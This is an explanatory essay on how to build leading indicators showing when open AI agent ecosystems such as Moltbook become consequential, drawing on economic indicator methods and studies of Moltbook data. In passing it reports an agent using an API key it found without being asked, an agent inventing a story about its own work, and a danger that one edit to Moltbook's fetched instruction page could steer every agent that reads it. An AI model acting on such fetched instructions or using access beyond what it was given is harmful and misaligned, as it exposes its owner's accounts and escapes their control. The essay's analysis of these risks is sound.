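# Leading Indicators That Open AI Agent Ecosystems Are Becoming Consequential

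## What open agent ecosystems are, and what makes one consequential

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can send an email, run a command, inspect the result and choose its next action from what it finds. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, pointed to a typical case. An agent received a voice message, converted it to another audio format, found an OpenAI API key and used the key to send the recording to a transcription service.

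Since early 2026, forums, payment systems and markets built for such agents have reported very large numbers of accounts, posts and transactions. Much of that activity had little effect on anyone outside them. The practical problem is to notice early when that changes, which first requires deciding what would count as a change.

Most agents work alone, or in a team under one owner. An agent ecosystem is open when agents of many unrelated owners can join it and no single company runs them all. Scott Alexander drew this contrast in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. Agents that share a project need something like a private Slack channel. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, raised the question of whether a place where every agent can talk to every other is also useful. A firm with ten thousand agents on its own servers has a closed system, because it knows each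 agent's instructions and can switch them all off. Nobody can do that in an open ecosystem. Each owner picks the model, writes the instructions and pays the bill, and the other participants see none of this. An ecosystem can be open in this sense even if one company owns the venue, as Meta has owned Moltbook since March 2026.

These ecosystems have three layers: places where agents talk, systems through which they pay, and markets or registries where they can be found. Moltbook is the best-known place for agents to talk. The payment layer includes x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web request with a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency. The third layer includes job boards and shops for agents, as well as ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents and their ratings on a blockchain.

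Early versions of all three appeared within days of Moltbook's launch. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander's follow-up after the site's first weekend, describes a "Shopify for AI Agents", a job board called ClawTasks, and an agent offering other agents $1 in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it. At least one agent seemed to have collected the dollar. Another site invited humans to do small jobs for agents, such as solving CAPTCHAs, but had no human or agent participants. Evidence about one layer is therefore weak evidence about the next, since a forum can be very busy while hardly any of its participants pay for anything.

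### OpenClaw, Moltbook and the heartbeat

Most Moltbook accounts run on OpenClaw, a free personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it as Warelay on 24 November 2025, and after several other names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. It runs on the owner's computer and uses an outside model such as Claude or GPT. Owners give it instructions through ordinary messaging apps and extend it with "skills", bundles of written instructions that sometimes include scripts. By the end of January the project had over 114,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Willison.

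Moltbook was built with the same software. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, installed OpenClaw on a Mac mini and described to the agent a Reddit-like site where only agents could post. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, a column by the journalist Casey Newton, reports that Schlicht and the agent soon had a working prototype. Five days after he began, the site had a claimed 1.5 million agents, which had posted a little over 124,000 times in nearly 15,000 forums. On those figures, at least nine accounts in ten had never posted.

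An agent joins Moltbook when its owner sends it a link to a page on the site. The page has commands for downloading Moltbook's skill files, registering an account, and reading and writing posts. The owner then confirms ownership with a public post on X. Another instruction has the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat list, the standing instructions that OpenClaw works through on a timer. This instruction accounts for much of the activity that followed.

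Much of the argument about autonomy depends on the heartbeat, which is a timer. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some types of Anthropic login. Each time, the software sends the model a fixed prompt as if the owner had typed it. The prompt instructs the model to read the checklist, follow it strictly, and reply with a set acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. By default, the software keeps that acknowledgement out of the owner's chat. Under the checklist's Moltbook entry, if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent downloads a page of instructions from moltbook.com, follows it, and records the time.

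A timer can send an agent back to the site at three in the morning without anyone asking it to that night. But a person agreed to this arrangement once and can change the interval or set it to zero. If a hundred thousand agents come back every day, that may show only that their owners haven't changed the setting.

Willison also noticed that agents with this entry fetch instructions from the internet and carry them out several times a day, so their owners depend on the site's operator staying honest and on nobody breaking into the site. They depend on this regardless of the quality of the forum's conversation.

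### The dispute over Moltbook

On 6 February 2026, MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's article "Moltbook was peak AI theater", which the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted at length in *On Moltbook* (2026). People posing as bots had written many of the viral comments, and the article described even the bots' own posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, told the magazine that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

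Part of this is well supported. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the regular rhythm of the heartbeat to separate undirected posts from prompted ones, and concluded that humans had overwhelmingly driven the viral stories. Platformer reports that many of the most popular X posts about Moltbook were fake, including the screenshots that led the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to call Moltbook the most incredible "takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently.

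Greyling's version goes too far, though, because the heartbeat exists so that an agent can act without explicit direction at the time. Alexander also had some direct evidence. He sent his own agent to the site, and its comments resembled everybody else's. He reasoned that too many comments arrived too fast for owners to be dictating all the text. He expected prompts to range from "post about whatever you want" through a suggested topic to text for the agent to copy word for word. Fortune (2026) published a description of the middle case, in which a human steers the subject and an AI writes the post. Sorting posts into human and machine misses that case, which may well be the most common.

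Most of those who thought Moltbook was important did not defend its posts. Kowalkiewicz, a professor of digital economy at QUT Business School in Australia, sent his own bot to the site and found the content "mind-numbingly dull". He was interested in the infrastructure, which let agents find a website, open accounts and interact there by themselves. Kantrowitz (2026), in *MoltBook Is A Warning*, thought the site was mostly roleplay this time but worried about what happens when it isn't, since these bots can control computers as well as talk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw it as the first "agent ecology" at scale in real-world conditions.

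Newton called the site a Rorschach test and thought both the sceptics and the enthusiasts could be right. They could, because the sceptics were asking who was behind the posts, while the enthusiasts were asking what the technology might later do. Neither answer establishes what effect a network has on the outside world now.

### Real causes and real effects

Alexander came closest to a usable test. He asked about external causes and effects, and set aside whether agents have inner experiences because he thought the answer had no effect on the world.

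A post has real causes if it reflects something true outside the forum. Suppose an agent posts that it hates its work on a cryptocurrency site. An observer can check whether it is working on such a site, and whether such complaints become more frequent when the project has many bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. If the owner later tells the agent to make money, lets it choose between a crypto site and a drop-shipping business, and it now leans towards drop-shipping, then "annoyed" is a fair summary of its condition and the post carried information. Alexander also found a post that failed this test. An agent thanked another for a workflow that had saved it from spending "weeks" on design debates. No agent of the time could work on such a question for weeks, so the story was invented, though it read like a genuine exchange of know-how.

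A forum for agents has real effects when what happens on it changes something outside it. Agents on Moltbook founded religions. If one of these forbade using software tools on the Sabbath, a programmer who had sent an agent there for fun might find that work stopped one day a week. Alexander's more serious example is memory. Agents wrote at length about losing theirs between sessions, and some proposed technical fixes. Those threads would have a real effect if they led to working memory software that people could attach to their own agents.

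Alexander used a story to show that pretending can have real effects. A man playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair keeps asking what a real barbarian would do, and does it so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the local bank, defeats the police and overthrows the mayor. By then it hardly matters whether he is still acting. Moltbook had produced no comparable effects, and Alexander judged it "not too real yet". He blamed the models' short time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, it was about four hours on programming tasks, which is long enough to write a manifesto but not to run a church. By December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his verdict needs checking again.

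The two tests do not account for size. The $1 review passes because an offer on an agent forum led to a payment, and a billion-dollar market would also pass.

They also leave out whether the effect would have happened anyway. Eudaemon_0, one of the most prominent accounts on Moltbook, campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, and the messaging app it favoured was made by the account's human owner. If people installed the app, the campaign had a real effect in Alexander's sense, but the owner would presumably have promoted the app somewhere else without Moltbook. The same problem applies to a well-known car purchase, which Platformer lists among the things agents had done in the real world, in a passage on why their interactions with each other matter. In Willison's account, an OpenClaw agent negotiated by email with several dealers for an owner who wanted a car. The agent may have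 saved the owner time or money, but no agent network was involved, and the sale would have gone through without Moltbook.

Activity on an agent platform can have real consequences even when a human faked it. An account called Shellraiser declared itself king of Moltbook and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents Alexander believed were on the site. He attributed the votes to a human who used a voting exploit to help sell a coin. The coin showed a market value of $4.35 million, though he did not trust that figure. The episode is worthless as evidence about AI behaviour, but people who bought the coin could still have lost money.

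### Permeability

The tests assess one post at a time, while *Virtual Agent Economies* treats the same property as belonging to a whole economy. The paper, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, studies the "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. It sorts such economies along two dimensions.

One dimension is origin. An intentional economy is built on purpose, for instance to test agents safely, while an emergent one arises as a by-product of many people adopting the technology. The other dimension is permeability, which the paper defines as the extent to which developments inside the sandbox can influence the outside, and vice versa. A regulator might want agents for a high-risk sector tested first in an impermeable market. In an economy that is both emergent and fully permeable, agents in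 effect take part in the ordinary human economy. The paper predicts a drift towards this outcome unless somebody intervenes.

Permeability results from many actors' separate choices and depends partly on how much of all economic activity passes through the sandbox. An agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would be useless, but partial barriers are possible. A currency that only agents use, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, would partly protect everyone else's savings from fast trading among agents. A payment system that runs on dollar-pegged tokens provides much less protection.

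The definition covers influence in both directions, which helps with the dispute over Moltbook. An owner who dictates a post is influencing the forum from outside, and Schneier's source, in speaking of puppetry, describes a forum wide open to that kind of influence. Consequence depends on the influence that flows out, and heavy inward influence does not show that the outward flow is small. Permeability is also only a capacity. An agent market may be connected to the banking system at every point and still transmit nothing to it if nothing of substance is happening inside the market.

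### Economic and operational leverage

An ecosystem is consequential when it changes money, resources, decisions or systems outside itself in ways that would not have happened without it. It is theatrical when it looks like social or economic life and has little effect beyond its own boundary, whoever writes the posts. For any outcome in the outside world, the quantity of interest is a difference:

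effect = outcome with the network − outcome without it

Nobody can observe the second term directly, so measuring it requires a comparison, for example with similar firms that never joined the ecosystem. Making that comparison is the hardest part of any sound measurement.

Economic leverage is the network's power to change how much people or firms outside it earn, spend or lose. High turnover alone does not establish it, because two agents with the same owner could pay each other a thousand times and the only net effect on the owner would be the fees paid.

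Operational leverage is the power to change what people decide or what machines do outside the network, such as which code runs, who can get into a system, or whether a service stays up. It can be large even where no money moves. For example, Moltbook's agents fetch a page of instructions every few hours, so a single edit to that page could reach every agent still set to fetch it, including agents with access to their owners' private email. Willison described this in January 2026 as a danger, not as something that had happened. A channel that could be used this way is weaker evidence than one that has been used, but it is visible earlier.

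Neither kind of leverage requires autonomy. Investors lost money in the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe stock market collapse. The programs involved were scripted trading algorithms, far simpler than today's agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite the common explanation that automated trading set off the collapse, as programs reacted to one another faster than people could step in.

An agent on Moltbook illustrates the reverse case. It proposed a study of its fellow agents, and Alexander found the idea rather interesting and wanted to know the result. The agent posted about it once, produced no workable plan and never returned to it. Projects there usually ended this way unless a human pushed them along. Three days after the site launched, Alexander described it as a graveyard of abandoned projects, most of which had attracted only the agent that started them. Even if the agent that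 proposed the study acted entirely independently, it had no effect outside the forum.

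## How a leading indicator is built and tested

Researchers can measure a network's effect on the outside world only after the effect has occurred, so an early warning has to come from a leading indicator, a measurable signal that tends to change before the outcome of interest does. Economists have worked on such indicators since the 1930s, first for recoveries from recession and later for currency crises. Their methods carry over fairly well to networks of AI agents, with the large exception that hardly anyone had a motive to fake the economists' data.

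### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Moore's *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals and Recessions* traces the first list of leading indicators to December 1937. The American economy was contracting sharply, and a public agency asked the National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics were most likely to show that the contraction would soon end. Mitchell and Burns went through 487 monthly and quarterly series and kept 71 for their reply, *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (1938).

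They first dated the revivals. They took rough dates from reports in the trade and financial press and adjusted them towards the month around which the upturns in individual series clustered. They then counted how many months before or after each of these "reference dates" a series had turned up. As a rule, a series made the list if it led at two-thirds or more of the revivals in its period, lagged at two-thirds or more, or turned within three months of the reference date at two-thirds or more. Even good series varied in their timing. Over fifteen cycles between 1879 and 1933, pig iron production turned up three months early on average, but the individual turns ranged from thirteen months early to one month late.

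A leading series usually turns before general business activity does, a coincident series turns with it, and a lagging series turns after it. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) uses leading indicators to forecast turning points, coincident indicators to define them, and lagging indicators to confirm them. Nonfarm employment is one of its coincident indicators.

For an agent network, the money that outside firms are currently earning or losing through it would be a coincident indicator. Annual accounts and court judgments would be lagging indicators. A rise in the amounts that owners let their agents spend without asking might be a leading indicator, since an agent needs the permission before it can spend the money. The number of accounts on Moltbook cannot be classified yet, because that would require showing that it moved before, with or after a dated effect on the outside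 world, and so far there is no such date.

Mitchell and Burns also described an ideal indicator. It would cover half a century or longer and lead every revival by the same interval, preferably six months. It would move smoothly, so that every change of direction was meaningful, and swing widely enough to give some indication of the size of the coming change. Its connection with general business would give good reason to expect it to keep behaving as it had. They found no series that met all five conditions, and they thought it unsafe to judge from one series or a few.

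Data on open agent ecosystems do not meet the first condition because Moltbook opened only in January 2026. Without a track record, the case for an indicator depends on the last condition, the mechanism that connects it to the outcome.

The 1938 list came out in May, and the recovery began in June. According to *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, the first signs of recovery appeared in the leading series that Mitchell and Burns had identified. But this is only one success, and counting only successes leaves out the times when an indicator rose and no recovery followed.

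### The signals approach

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, counted the false alarms as well. They monitored series such as exports and the deviation of the real exchange rate from its trend. When a series crosses a set threshold, their method treats this as a signal that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. Every month of data for every country then falls into one of four boxes:

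| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

A good indicator puts nearly all the months in A and D. The noise-to-signal ratio measures how far it falls short, by dividing the rate of false alarms by the rate of correct alarms:

noise-to-signal = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

A perfect indicator would score 0. An indicator that scores 1 signals equally often whether or not a crisis is coming, so its signal carries no information.

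The same table works with agent networks in place of months. Suppose observers follow 100 networks, of which 10 become consequential. The signal, say a certain volume of payments, appears in 6 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. The false-alarm rate is 18/90, or 0.2, and the correct-alarm rate is 6/10, or 0.6. The ratio of false-alarm rate to correct-alarm rate is therefore about 0.33. Before looking at the signal, an observer would give each network a 10% chance of becoming consequential. Of the 24 networks that show the signal, 6 become consequential, so the chance rises to 25%. For a network without the signal, it falls to 4 in 76, or about 5%.

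There is a shortcut for this calculation:

odds after a signal = odds before it / noise-to-signal ratio

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9. Dividing by one-third makes them 3 to 9, which is again 25%. If only 1 network in 100 became consequential, the odds would start at 1 to 99 and the same indicator would raise them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. An indicator with a low ratio can therefore still produce many false alarms. Even in the original example, three-quarters of the alarms are false, because the ratio compares rates and nine times as many networks could set off a false alarm as a correct one.

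The result also depends on the threshold. Suppose a stricter one produces a signal in only 3 of the 10 consequential networks and 3 of the other 90. The ratio improves from 0.33 to 0.11 and half the alarms are now correct, but the indicator misses 7 of the 10 consequential networks. Kaminsky and her co-authors set their thresholds to balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises. The right balance depends on who is using the indicator. An investor considering buying into a network might prefer the stricter threshold, while a security team that can check an alarm in an afternoon would presumably want the looser one.

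A threshold fitted to past crises will look good on those crises, so a fair test needs new ones. The Asian crisis of 1997 supplied several. Edison extended the system in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, though it had several weaknesses, including many false alarms. Berg and Pattillo (1999), two IMF economists, also tested the approach, and it did better than guesswork. That result is modest for a method based on decades of data from many countries, which is a reason to expect less from any indicator of agent activity.

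### Goodhart's law and the cost of faking

The promoters of an agent network have a reason to inflate whatever number investors and journalists are watching, whereas few governments would have distorted their exports to rank higher in an economist's table. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, described the problem now known as Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply the law to any measure that becomes a target.

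In the worked example, suppose the signal becomes known as a mark of importance and 36 more of the unimportant networks produce it, for instance by paying themselves. False alarms rise from 18 to 54, while nothing changes for the networks that do become consequential.

| | Honest data | After faking |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, becomes consequential (A) | 6 | 6 |
| Signal, does not (B) | 18 | 54 |
| No signal, becomes consequential (C) | 4 | 4 |
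| No signal, does not (D) | 72 | 36 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.33 | 1 |
| Chance of becoming consequential, given a signal | 25% | 10% |

After the faking, a network with the signal has the same 10% chance as any other. An observer who still relies on the 25% from last year's data will overestimate the chance by a factor of 2.5 and couldn't detect the error from the new payment counts alone.

Economists have a theory of which signals survive this kind of pressure. Michael Spence's model of the job market, published in 1973, starts from an employer who cannot observe how able an applicant is. A degree can still separate the able from the less able, even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as the less able find it much harder to complete. Applied to agent networks, the condition is:

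cost to a genuine network < gain from being believed < cost to a faker

The signal has to cost much less for a network with real customers than for one without them. High cost alone is not enough, because a network that burned a million dollars in public would show only that someone had the money.

A threshold of $1 million in monthly payments is easy to fake if it counts every payment. An operator who controls both the buying and the selling wallets gets the money back each time, so reaching the threshold costs only the fees. If fees were 0.1%, they would total $1,000, and almost any gain in publicity would cover that. Raw counts of x402 payments can be inflated this way. Faking is harder if the threshold counts only payments from established firms with no tie to the operator. A faker would have to find such firms and compensate them for taking part, which could cost close to the full $1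 million and would leave witnesses.

The potential gain from faking a signal matters as much as the cost of faking it. Shellraiser's upvotes on Moltbook probably cost almost nothing, yet they helped promote a coin with a displayed value of several million dollars. When the potential gain is that large, a signal that costs $50,000 to fake is still weak evidence.

### Conditional trees

The signals approach evaluates an indicator that someone has already proposed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has a method for finding candidate indicators. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a remote outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100.

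The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and 3 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on short-term predictions. Each interviewee first gave a probability for the final outcome. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise this probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new probability assuming it had happened. Most interviews repeated this for two later dates, producing a chain of events leading towards the outcome. A separate team then turned the ideas into 75 questions, most with exact conditions for a yes or no answer.

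To rank the questions, the team used the value of information, which measures how far an answer would move a forecaster's belief on average. With U for the final outcome and c for the early event, it is:

VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U given c), P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U given not c), P(U)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The formula weights each answer by its probability, so an event scores low if it almost certainly won't happen, however shocking it would be, or if it is likely but wouldn't change the forecast. Dividing the result by the forecaster's total uncertainty about U gives the share of that uncertainty the answer would remove.

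The same formula applies to the payment signal from the worked example, which appears in 24% of networks. The signal raises the probability from 10% to 25% if present and lowers it to about 5% if absent, so knowing whether it is there removes about 10% of the uncertainty. After the faking, the probability stays at 10% either way, so knowing removes none of the uncertainty.

Scores in the study were mostly lower. The best question for 2030 was about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or the internet. It removed 3.55% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. Questions from the interviews that were due to resolve by 2030 were still nine times as informative as popular AI questions from public forecasting sites. But only eight superforecasters took part, and the top score was largely due to one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance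 and said it would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold.

One of the questions is close to the subject of agent economies. It concerned AI systems buying goods and services autonomously by 2030, and the two groups disagreed about it:

| AI autonomous purchasing by 2030 | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 35% | 54% |
| Change in extinction risk if it happens | none | 1.6 times higher |
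| Uncertainty removed | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Rank among 2030 questions | last of 8 | 2nd of 7 |

Only four experts answered, so the gap could be noise. The ratings also concern extinction, and someone could think autonomous purchasing is irrelevant to human survival but excellent evidence of agents' economic weight. A tree for economic weight would need its own interviews.

Any one of three conditions would settle this question as a yes. An executive at a large retailer, wholesaler or manufacturer could state that AI performs at least 40% of the company's purchasing on its own. A survey could find that S&P 500 companies complete an average of 10% of their purchasing without direct human involvement. Or products built to make complex purchasing decisions autonomously could reach $10 billion in revenue or one million users. The user count is by far the easiest figure to inflate, since a vendor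 can give accounts away. Because meeting one condition is enough, the whole question is as easy to manipulate as that count.

### Canaries for AI progress

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes finding early warning signs by mapping how milestones depend on each other, whereas conditional trees use people's probabilities. Experts first list the milestones on the way to some major change. Together they draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. An early warning sign, or "canary" (after the birds miners kept to detect bad air), is a milestone with many outgoing arrows or one that all later milestones depend on.

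They used voter manipulation to illustrate a social harm. For this example, they assumed campaigners would name the poor conversation of social bots as the main obstacle, because people stop talking once they notice they are chatting with a bot. Progress in language processing would then be the indicator to watch. For machines that match an average adult on economically relevant tasks, they used interviews with 25 experts and identified three candidate indicators, one of which was flexible memory. They drew the map for this example themselves and offered it only as an illustration, so the method remained untested.

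Language models have become fluent in conversation since 2021, so the obstacle in the voter example is gone and the canary would have been triggered. This does not show that anyone has swung an election this way, because a canary of this kind marks only the point at which something becomes possible. In an agent economy, the equivalent might be a reliable way for an agent to check work it has bought from a stranger, since large-scale hiring between agents would be reckless without one. Its arrival would justify closer attention to the hiring data, but it would not show that agents were hiring each other.

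Cremer and Whittlestone suggested a low threshold for what counts as a canary. They accepted that some canaries would be false alarms because they thought it better to spend slightly too much on monitoring than to miss a major change. A low threshold is reasonable when an alarm leads only to more monitoring, but it would be a poor rule for an alarm that triggers regulation or a large investment. They also noted that a warning helps only if there is a delay between the milestone and what follows, and that the delay might sometimes be very short.

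### Five tests for an indicator

An indicator first needs lead time, because one that moves together with the outcome gives nobody time to act. Useful lead time runs from the day the number is published to the day the effect arrives. A statistic that turns three months before the effect but is published two months late gives one month's warning. Whether that is enough depends on the response, since a company can revoke its agents' passwords in an hour but a legislature may need years to act.

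The false-alarm rate is the share of unimportant networks that show the signal. Measuring it requires a threshold and a period that are fixed before the data come in. Otherwise, an indicator's promoter could keep extending the deadline and never have to count an alarm as false.

The cost to fake an indicator can be estimated as the least an interested party would have to spend to push the number over the threshold. That cost then has to be compared with what the party would gain. The comparison can change quickly, because the gain from faking rises once an indicator attracts attention, and better agents may make faking cheaper.

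An indicator also needs a proper denominator. If 1,000 agents cause 10 security incidents in one year and 10,000 agents cause 20 in the next, the count has doubled while the rate per agent has fallen from 1% to 0.2%. The count measures total harm, and the rate measures how dangerous a typical agent is. For economic leverage, the natural denominator is usually something outside the network, such as all purchases by the firms concerned. McCaslin and her co-authors use a country's population as the denominator in their question about AI systems shutting people out. One condition is that AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from their money for a year or more. For comparison, their notes mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over possible financial crime.

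Finally, an indicator needs a public source that will still exist when it is checked. The owner of a venue such as Moltbook can remove a statistics page or redefine an "active agent" at any time. A public blockchain is a safer source, although its records do not show who controls a wallet. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of ten questions from the extinction study, runs until July 2100, far beyond the life of most websites. Some questions in the study include fallbacks in case a source is lost. One relies on the leadership of Anthropic "or its successor", and another names a panel to decide if the original judge is unavailable.

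### When there are no past cases

The main objection is that the data needed for this arithmetic do not exist. Mitchell and Burns had reference dates going back to 1855, and Kaminsky and her co-authors could check their thresholds against past currency crises. No open agent ecosystem has clearly become consequential, so any error rate attached to an indicator today is a guess. Real networks are also less independent than the 100 in the worked example. Many agents run on the same software, and one fashion or bug could set off the signal in most networks at once, so a hundred cases might provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

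Expert judgment is not a reliable way to choose indicators. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study rated the questions twice, spending about one minute on each question the first time and about twenty the second. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.03. A question about revenue from deep learning ranked second in the longer round, although everyone who rated it in the quick round had given it no value.

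Cremer and Whittlestone answered the general form of this objection by arguing that, without an explicit method, people will still act on private estimates, which are likely to be wrong more often. Written estimates can at least be compared with events, and Cremer and Whittlestone thought tracking predictions was the only way to learn how accurate their method was.

An analyst can correct a guessed false-alarm rate mechanically as new cases come in. Suppose the guess is 20% and is given the weight of ten observed networks, as if 2 of 10 unimportant networks had shown the signal. The next ten networks all turn out to be unimportant, and 6 of them show the signal. The estimate becomes 8 in 20, or 40%. If the correct-alarm rate is still 60%, the noise-to-signal ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.67, and a signal now raises the probability that a network is important from 10% to about 14%, instead of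 to 25%.

AI may make this kind of checking much less work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents that search the web to generate 1,499 varied forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. McCaslin's team needed two dozen interviews and a group of question writers to produce 75 questions, though these were designed to be informative about one particular outcome.

Evidence on false alarms can build up now, because many networks attract attention but never become consequential, and each adds evidence when its deadline passes. Under the 24-month deadline that Kaminsky and her co-authors used, a signal from Moltbook's opening week could not count as false until early 2028. A six-month deadline would provide evidence sooner, but it would count slow successes as failures. The rate of correct alarms, the other half of the ratio, will remain a guess until some networks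 become consequential.

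## Studies of agent social networks

Moltbook is the source of most public data on how agents behave when no single company runs them all. Anyone can crawl its posts, comments and profiles, and researchers have collected millions of them. These records show which account posted what and when, but not who prompted a post or what the agent did afterwards on its owner's computer.

### Registrations, memecoins and a purchase

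A few days after Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, the security firm Wiz discovered that the site had left its database open to anyone. The records linked those agents to roughly 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. The site set no limit on how fast one person could register agents, and Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, reported registering 500,000 accounts with a single agent. The database also held the keys that agents used to post, and Li notes that until the site reset them, anyone with a key could post under that agent's name.

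Nobody really knows how many people are behind Moltbook's agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, 99.99% of which controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. This seems to contradict Wiz's earlier count, but Wiz counted registrations, which take a single automated request, while Zerhoudi's team counted agents whose profiles named an owner. One person could also hold several X accounts, and somebody with fifty empty ones would look like fifty independent owners. The median owner account had no followers, and 71% had neither a picture nor a biography. In an earlier sample, Li found that 31% of agents belonged to batches with near-identical names, including 167 variants of "coalition_node".

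Far fewer agents were active than were registered. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counted 6,159 agents that posted or commented in the first three and a half days. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) counted 183,565 over the six months to 31 July, about 12% of the registered total that Moltbook had claimed in its first week. Comment totals are hardly more reliable than registration totals. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February, and they wrote almost all of these on 5 February itself.

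One memecoin, a cryptocurrency that trades on a joke or a fashion, rose 1,800% on what Li calls the premise of machine sentience. Such a price reflects how many people want to buy into a story, and the story can be false. On Moltbook itself, Zerhoudi's team found that a single community, m/general, held 63% of all posts, and that 64% of those were automated commands to mint tokens. They also extracted 12,470 Ethereum addresses from the site and found that 3,529 had a transaction history. A transaction history alone does not show that a post led to commerce, because in several of the cases they sampled, the transactions came well before the Moltbook post.

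Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, about a month after daily active agents peaked at 33,790 on 11 February. Posting kept falling in the months after the sale. A buyer may want the staff, the name or a head start on a rival, even if the network has no effect on the outside world. An acquisition is also a single event, so observers cannot track a rate over time.

### Li's timing test

Li's test for human prompting uses timestamps alone. An agent that posts on a heartbeat should leave fairly even gaps between posts, whereas a person typing prompts should leave uneven ones. The coefficient of variation (CoV) measures the unevenness:

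CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours. The first leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean gap is 4.0 hours, and the gaps differ from it by 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0. Squaring these differences, averaging them and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 hours. Dividing that by the mean gives a CoV of about 0.02. The second agent leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 15.4 hours. Its mean gap is also 4.0 hours, but its standard deviation is about 6.6 hours, so its CoV is about 1.65.

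Li called agents with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced, and treated everything in between as ambiguous. The method used only posts, because agents may write comments in immediate reaction to something. It also required at least five posts per agent. Of the 55,932 agents in fourteen days of data, 9,838 qualified:

| CoV | Li's reading | Agents | Share of those classified |
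|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The remaining 82% of agents had posted too rarely to classify. The 15.3% is therefore under 3% of all the agents in the data.

An agent can wake on a perfectly regular schedule and still fall outside the autonomous band. If it posts with probability p on each visit, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits will have gaps of 4, 8, 12 hours and so on, and a CoV of about 0.71. To score below 0.5, it has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that often chooses not to post therefore scores as less autonomous, even though making that choice is arguably a sign of autonomy.

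On 5 February, during the two weeks Li studied, Moltbook also shortened the check interval in its instruction file from four hours to 30 minutes, according to Zerhoudi's team. An agent that posted on every visit for 40 hours before the change and 40 hours after it would leave ten gaps of four hours and eighty of half an hour. Its CoV would be about 1.24, so it would count as human-influenced even though it followed the schedule exactly.

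Fully automated agents can also have irregular timing, because some scripts run without a heartbeat. Zerhoudi's team looked at the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their data and found that 99 had irregular timing. One had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, faster than any person could type. Their measure included comments, so it isn't identical to Li's. Li concedes that regular timing can mislead too, because an owner can schedule prompts at regular intervals.

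### Checks on the timing test

Li compared the timing classes with two other possible signs of human control: content, such as promotional language or phrases suggesting a completed assignment, and the owner's X profile, such as whether it had any followers. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 in both cases. Li interprets this to mean that the three signals capture separate dimensions of human influence, but the same result would be expected if timing had little to do with human influence. Nobody had a set of posts with known authorship that could settle the question.

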